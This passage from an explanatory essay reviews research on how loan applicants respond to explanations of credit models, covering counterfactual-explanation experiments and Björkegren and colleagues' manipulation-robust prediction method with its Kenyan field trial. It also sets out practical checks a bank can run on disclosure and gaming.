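All this theory assumes that people either follow a recommendation or ignore it. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, gave people advice that could clash with circumstances the algorithm had no data on. They recruited participants online for three experiments and analysed results from 100, 100 and 102 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks.

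Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had a rating from 0 to 5 in each of four skills, and a logistic regression determined who was accepted. Participants could choose up to four courses for the student over three semesters, and each course raised one skill by a point. They earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded, and a larger one if it succeeded sooner. They were told that a student who took too long might be evicted and have to drop out.

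Each refusal letter contained an explanation. In the first experiment, it was either a counterfactual (a set of ratings that would have been accepted) or a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the reasons American lenders give. In half the tasks, a student could finish the courses implied by the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, because of the timetable, those courses took three semesters, although a different choice would have worked in two.

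The second experiment compared the list with a bar chart of the skills' relative importance, and the third compared it with a pair of counterfactuals. The table gives the average number of semesters for successful applications.

| Explanation in the letter | Applications accepted | Semesters, no conflict | Semesters, timetable conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
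| Experiment 1: ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Experiment 2: bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Experiment 2: ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| Experiment 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Experiment 3: ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not get significantly more students accepted than the list, and it made them much slower when it conflicted with the timetable. Most participants copied the counterfactual even when that meant waiting for the third semester. With the list, more of them weighed speed against success, for instance by skipping the most important skill when its courses came too late. Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by about 16 percentage points. Participants were also faster when one of the two fitted the timetable, taking 2.13 semesters on average against 2.34 with the list. When neither fitted, they were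 as slow as with a single counterfactual.

About three-quarters of participants in the first experiment preferred the counterfactual to the list, mostly because it was specific. A bank would therefore learn little about which letter served its customers better by asking which one they liked.

An application that copied the counterfactual exactly would always have been accepted, yet more than a fifth of the applications made with one failed. Some participants had adapted the advice, taking a few of the recommended courses and replacing others to save time. Vo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover people who do this. A loan applicant who cuts her card use to 30% instead of 20%, and saves a little more to make up for it, is guessing how the model will treat the change.

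The list may have done well because the acceptance rule was linear, so the same ranking held for every student, and because there were only four skills. A list would be less useful for a black-box model in which the value of one change depends on another. Participants advised imaginary students for a few cents, and every course counted as a real improvement, so the experiments provide no evidence about gaming.

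### Before recommending a change

A bank that is considering a recommendation should check the following:

1. **The promise.** Run the altered record through the model that will be in use when the applicant is likely to reapply. If the bank may retrain the model before then, it should say how long it will honour the result.
2. **The effect on repayment.** Find out whether people who made the change went on to repay as often as those who already had the same profile. If they defaulted more often, some of the change was not real improvement. A bank without such records can send the recommendation to a random sample of refused applicants first.
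3. **The cheapest way to fake it.** Compare the cost of faking the change with the value of the loan, and use the bank's own profits and losses to work out how much faking it could afford. Asking for a year of bank balances instead of three months would make borrowed savings harder to pass off as real.
4. **The distance past the cutoff.** Estimate defaults and profit if everyone who would gain by following the letter did so. A larger change gives the bank more protection but costs applicants more, so the bank should tell them if a smaller one would be enough.
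5. **The applicant's circumstances.** Ask which changes are realistic for her, and offer at least two that differ in kind, along with the main reasons for the refusal. The bank should also check that older applicants and other small groups receive advice they can use.

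## Training a model that can withstand disclosure

Withholding details and recommending particular changes both control what applicants learn. A bank can instead assume that applicants will learn everything, and choose a model that still predicts well when they do. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) explains how to train such a model and reports a field experiment in Kenya that tested the method. The American Economic Review lists the paper in its *Forthcoming Articles*, and the journal version has a long online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

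A strategy-robust rule is a decision rule trained on how the decision-maker expects people to behave once the rule is in force. Ordinary training picks the rule that best fits people's existing records. The strategy-robust method first measures how hard it is for people to change each behaviour. It uses those measurements to predict how people would respond to any rule the bank might publish, then picks the rule that fits best after they have responded. The bank accepts a slightly worse fit to its old records in exchange for a better fit to the ones it will receive.

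### How people respond to a linear rule

Suppose the score is a + b × x, where x is a single feature, and a higher score is always worth more, as when a lender sets credit limits in line with scores. Left to herself, a person would have the value x₀. She can move to x at a cost of ½c(x − x₀)², so small changes are cheap and each further step costs more than the last. She chooses x to maximise

a + bx − ½c(x − x₀)²

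One more unit of x gains her b and costs her c(x − x₀). She stops when the two are equal, which gives

x = x₀ + b/c

Her response is her natural behaviour plus the weight divided by the cost. The intercept a does not affect her choice because she gets it whatever she does. With several features, b becomes a list of weights and c becomes a table of costs, which can include cases where one change makes another easier.

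If changing x costs everyone the same, publishing the rule does not make its predictions worse. Everyone raises x by b/c, every score rises by b²/c, and the bank subtracts b²/c from the intercept. Applicants end up with the scores they would have had anyway, but each has incurred a cost of b²/(2c). In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, accuracy is likewise unchanged and the effort is wasted.

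The damage comes from differences in cost, because the bank cannot tell whether an applicant's x is naturally high or was easy for her to raise. Suppose the quality the bank wants to predict equals x₀, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the applicants cannot change the feature, the other half have a cost of c = 1, and the split is independent of x₀. A weight of 1 predicts perfectly until the bank publishes it. The second half then raise x by 1, which makes their scores 1 too high. The bank can lower the intercept by 0.5, but that leaves half of the scores 0.5 too high and the other half 0.5 too low, for a mean squared error of 0.25.

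A smaller weight gives people less reason to move. With a weight of b, the second half raise x by b, which adds b² to their scores. After the best adjustment to the intercept, this puts every score out by b²/2. A weight below 1 also understates the real differences between applicants, so the average squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴/4

where the first term is the understatement and the second is the effect of gaming. The error is smallest where b³ + 2b − 2 = 0. The solution is a weight of about 0.77, with an error of about 0.14. The people who game the rule also waste less, spending 0.30 each instead of 0.50.

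Ball (2019), in *Incentive-Compatible Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model where an intermediary scores people on behalf of someone else. The best linear score in that model puts less weight on features that some people can game more easily than others.

A feature that people can game does not always need a lower weight. If the people the bank wants to approve find the feature easier to change than others do, the change itself is a sign of quality, much like a degree that is easier for talented candidates to earn. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations of this kind, gaming reduced an ordinary rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, while the strategy-robust rule had an error of 10.4. When the same people found the feature harder to change, gaming raised the ordinary rule's error to 80.1, compared with 29.5 for the strategy-robust rule.

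### The experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through smartphone apps that score them on how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues quote a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. The researchers built a similar app with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and studied 1,557 adults who installed it. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, from calls and texts to battery levels. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock (2019) registered the trial in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* about two months before the tests of complete rules began.

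In the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured how easily people could change their behaviour. In some weeks a participant received a flat payment. In others, the app offered a reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the size of the reward at random, and occasionally deducted money instead. People responded roughly in proportion to the reward, as a quadratic cost implies, though less strongly to deductions.

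The table gives some of the estimated costs. The last column is 1 divided by the cost, which is the weekly increase in the behaviour that the formula predicts if the app pays one cent each time.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c (cents per action squared) | Extra actions for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
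| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Each different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Extra second on the average evening call | 19,761 | Almost none |

Changing one behaviour sometimes affected another. When the app rewarded missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. But the researchers couldn't measure most of these effects precisely enough to use them, and left them out of the final cost estimates.

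Somebody at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as somebody at the 10th. People who rated their technical skills as advanced found changes 9% easier on average, but this accounted for little of the variation between people.

In the last weeks of the trial, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic, the type of rule and whether to disclose the rule. The standard rules came from LASSO, a common method for fitting a linear formula with few features. No rule used more than three behaviours. Participants without disclosure knew only the characteristic and the maximum reward, while the others also saw the whole formula in plain words and sliders that calculated what they would earn. Nobody who had seen a rule for a characteristic was later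 tested on that characteristic without disclosure.

For income, the two rules set these payments, in shillings:

standard: 301 + 0.625 × calls made − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received

strategy-robust: 305 + 0.542 × calls made − 0.107 × texts sent − 0.121 × evening texts

The strategy-robust rule puts almost three-quarters less weight on texts sent, which are very easy to change, but only 13% less on calls. It also drops texts received and uses evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

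### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics (the square root of the average squared gap). The table shows averages over eight characteristics.

| | Standard rules | Strategy-robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rules 23% worse, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosed strategy-robust rules performed 9.3% worse than undisclosed standard ones, with a standard error of 4.2 points. This is the relevant comparison for an organisation that keeps an ordinary model secret and might replace it with a published strategy-robust one. Disclosure made the strategy-robust rules themselves 11% worse.

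The 2026 online appendix gives the same errors, so the percentages still hold. They replace the lower figures of 17% and 6% in a 2023 revision of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), an earlier version of the paper.

When the researchers disclosed both types of rule, the strategy-robust ones had 11% less error than the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Without disclosure, the two types performed about equally well. Participants who saw a formula mostly understood what to do. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 39% among people who had to guess. Secrecy therefore worked well here, but the trial ended in January 2020, before participants could ask a chatbot how high earners use their phones.

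The 23% is probably too high for a typical rule. The researchers chose characteristics partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, which they acknowledge favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. They added this criterion after registering the trial. Four of the eight characteristics were measures of phone use, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week, and a rule that infers past texting from present texting is very easy to game. For income, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by only 3.5%, from $3.55 to $3.68, and the gap between the two disclosed rules could easily have been due to chance.

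A check in the appendix also casts doubt on how much disclosure harms the standard rules. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis without participants who had earlier been rewarded for the same behaviours that a rule used. When disclosed, the strategy-robust rules still did better than the standard ones, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68. But the standard rules had an error of $5.12 when undisclosed, so disclosure no longer appeared to do any harm. The undisclosed figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45. Still, the evidence that strategy-robust rules cope better with disclosure is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much error disclosure adds.

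The cost estimates were more useful for identifying fragile rules than for predicting the size of their errors. The predicted error for the disclosed strategy-robust rules was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13, but for the standard rules it was $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. When the researchers removed the unexplained differences in people's ability to game, their model ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed no gaming. This fits the theory that gaming causes errors because its cost differs between people. The researchers also miscalculated the spread of ability until the last week of the trial, and discovered afterwards that their cost estimates were not the best fit to the data. Despite these mistakes, they estimate that the median strategy-robust rule achieved 90% of the possible improvement.

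### From phone records to bank loans

The experiment compared undisclosed linear rules with fully disclosed ones. Nobody received a surrogate explanation of a black-box model, so the results cannot show how people would respond to one. A bank that made its decisions with a published strategy-robust formula would not need a surrogate, but it would give up any extra accuracy a complex model provides. The trial did not measure that loss, because both types of rule were linear. The rules were also weak predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

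The stakes were small. Disclosed rules paid about $3.50 to $4 a week on average, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya but far smaller than a car loan. Under the formula for people's responses, if the score were worth ten times as much, everyone who can change the feature would change it ten times as much. In the worked case with half the applicants unable to change it, the best weight would then fall from 0.77 to 0.25, and the error would rise from 0.14 to 0.66, compared with 1 if the rule ignored the feature. A strategy-robust rule limits the damage from gaming, but it cannot keep a feature useful when the reward for faking it is large enough.

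A loan decision is also a yes or a no, not a payment that rises smoothly with the score. A bank would therefore have to predict which applicants would change their feature enough to be approved, instead of adding b/c to everyone's feature.

Every change in the Kenyan trial was gaming, since nobody earned more by making more calls. The method treats the quality that the rule predicts as fixed. If a bank applied the method to savings, it might give savings less weight because some applicants borrow the money, and honest applicants would then have less reason to save. The bank would need to predict both how many applicants would change their savings and how that change would affect repayment.

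The bank would also have to measure the costs, perhaps by paying volunteers to change one thing at a time, such as their card use. Björkegren and colleagues show how to adapt the calculation for a rule already in use, if its weights vary at random. They also show how to adapt it for people who appear only once, as many loan applicants do. When they used one randomly chosen week per person and averaged the results over many such draws, the estimates were almost identical to those from the full data.

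Asking people to guess is cheaper but much less reliable. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the US, how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for a given reward. The difficulty of changing each behaviour, as implied by their answers, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Respondents thought that making calls was about 1.4 times as hard to change as sending texts, but the measured ratio was about 14. A simulated income rule based on these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement possible with the measurements. For the intelligence test, the guesses brought no improvement.

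In this theory, being vague about the weights does not reduce gaming on average, because people care only about their expected score. Vagueness would deter them only if they disliked risk, as people facing an ambiguity set do to an extreme degree.

### Dropping features or retraining

A simpler defence is to drop the features that people can easily change. In the worked case, this would remove the bank's only source of information and raise its error to 1. With more features to choose from, the loss can be small. Björkegren and colleagues used their cost estimates to simulate rules restricted to behaviours that were harder to change. The table shows the predicted errors in dollars.

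| Rule | Income, undisclosed | Income, disclosed | Intelligence, undisclosed | Intelligence, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, any behaviour | 3.572 | 3.876 | 4.972 | 4.988 |
| Standard, costliest half of behaviours | 3.602 | 3.602 | 4.991 | 4.991 |
| Standard, costliest quarter | 3.615 | 3.615 | 4.999 | 4.999 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.584 | 3.591 | 4.973 | 4.975 |

For income, dropping the half of the behaviours that were easier to manipulate gave nearly all the improvement of the strategy-robust rule. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than keeping the standard rule, but all the differences for intelligence are tiny. The simulation also relies on the same estimates that exaggerated how badly standard rules would do. A bank that has not measured how hard any behaviour is to manipulate could reasonably start by dropping a few features that are plainly easy to fake, such as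 the number of cards.

Dropping every changeable feature would make the model impossible to game, but it would also leave refused applicants with no recourse. The woman who was refused a loan could cut her card use and save £2,000, and her score would stay the same.

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them periodically on recent data. In the worked case, a bank that starts with a weight of 1 and retrains after people respond would move to 0.80, then to 0.86, and settle at about 0.85. Its error would be about 0.15, slightly worse than the strategy-robust rule's 0.14. Each time it retrains, the bank treats people's latest behaviour as fixed, so it never accounts for how a lower weight would also reduce gaming.

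Retraining can fail much more badly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three features, which half of the people could change ten times as easily as the other half. The standard rule's squared error was 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 after people responded to the rule. Retraining on only the latest data swung between two very different rules and was still doing so after 1,000 rounds, with an error of at least 1,000 in every round reported. When they retrained on all the data collected so far, the error fell to about 10 by the third rule and eventually settled at 7.2, compared with 6.9 for the strategy-robust rule. They chose the figures to make gaming very damaging, so the simulation shows what can happen rather than predicting what will.

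In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it ended up worse than no retraining. A website may complete four rounds in a month, but a bank has to wait for borrowers to repay or default before it can learn from each round, and it bears the losses in the meantime.

### Randomising disclosure at a bank

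The Kenyan researchers could measure the harm from disclosure because they randomly chose who saw the rule. A bank can do the same with its own model. Before people apply, it would give a randomly chosen group of prospective applicants exactly the information it is thinking of publishing, whether that is the full formula or a surrogate explanation. It would judge everyone by the same model and still give everyone whatever explanation the law requires.

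Applicants talk to one another, so it would be safer to randomise by town or branch than by person. The trial also has to last long enough for people to change their records and for loans to default. A three-month trial would detect people who borrow money to inflate their balances but miss those who save for a year.

Measuring the result is harder for a bank than it was in Kenya, where the researchers knew everyone's income from a survey. A bank sees repayment only from the people it lends to, and disclosure may change who those people are. Profit per applicant gets round much of this problem because it counts both the number of loans and how they turn out. Suppose, as before, that the bank gains £700 when a borrower repays and loses £1,300 when one defaults, and that the trial produces these results:

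| | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loans granted | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| Borrowers who repay | 92% | 90% |
| Profit per applicant | £432 | £420 |

Disclosure appears to cost the bank £12 per applicant, about 3% of its profit. But the standard error of that estimate is about £11 even if the bank randomised individual applicants, so the true cost could be zero. With 50,000 applicants in each group, the standard error would fall to about £3.50. Randomising by branch would require even more applicants. A small lender might have to pool its results with other lenders' or settle for ruling out a large loss.

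The same trial can show whether people gamed the model or improved. The bank would compare repayment among borrowers with similar records in different groups. If 92% of those with £2,000 in savings repay when the rule is undisclosed and 85% do when it is disclosed, some of the savings in the disclosed group were probably borrowed. If the rates are the same, the people who raised their balances seem to have become better risks, and the bank has little reason to hide the target. To find out whether a strategy-robust rule would reduce the bank's losses from disclosure, the bank would need four groups, as in Kenya, with each rule disclosed to one group and undisclosed to another.
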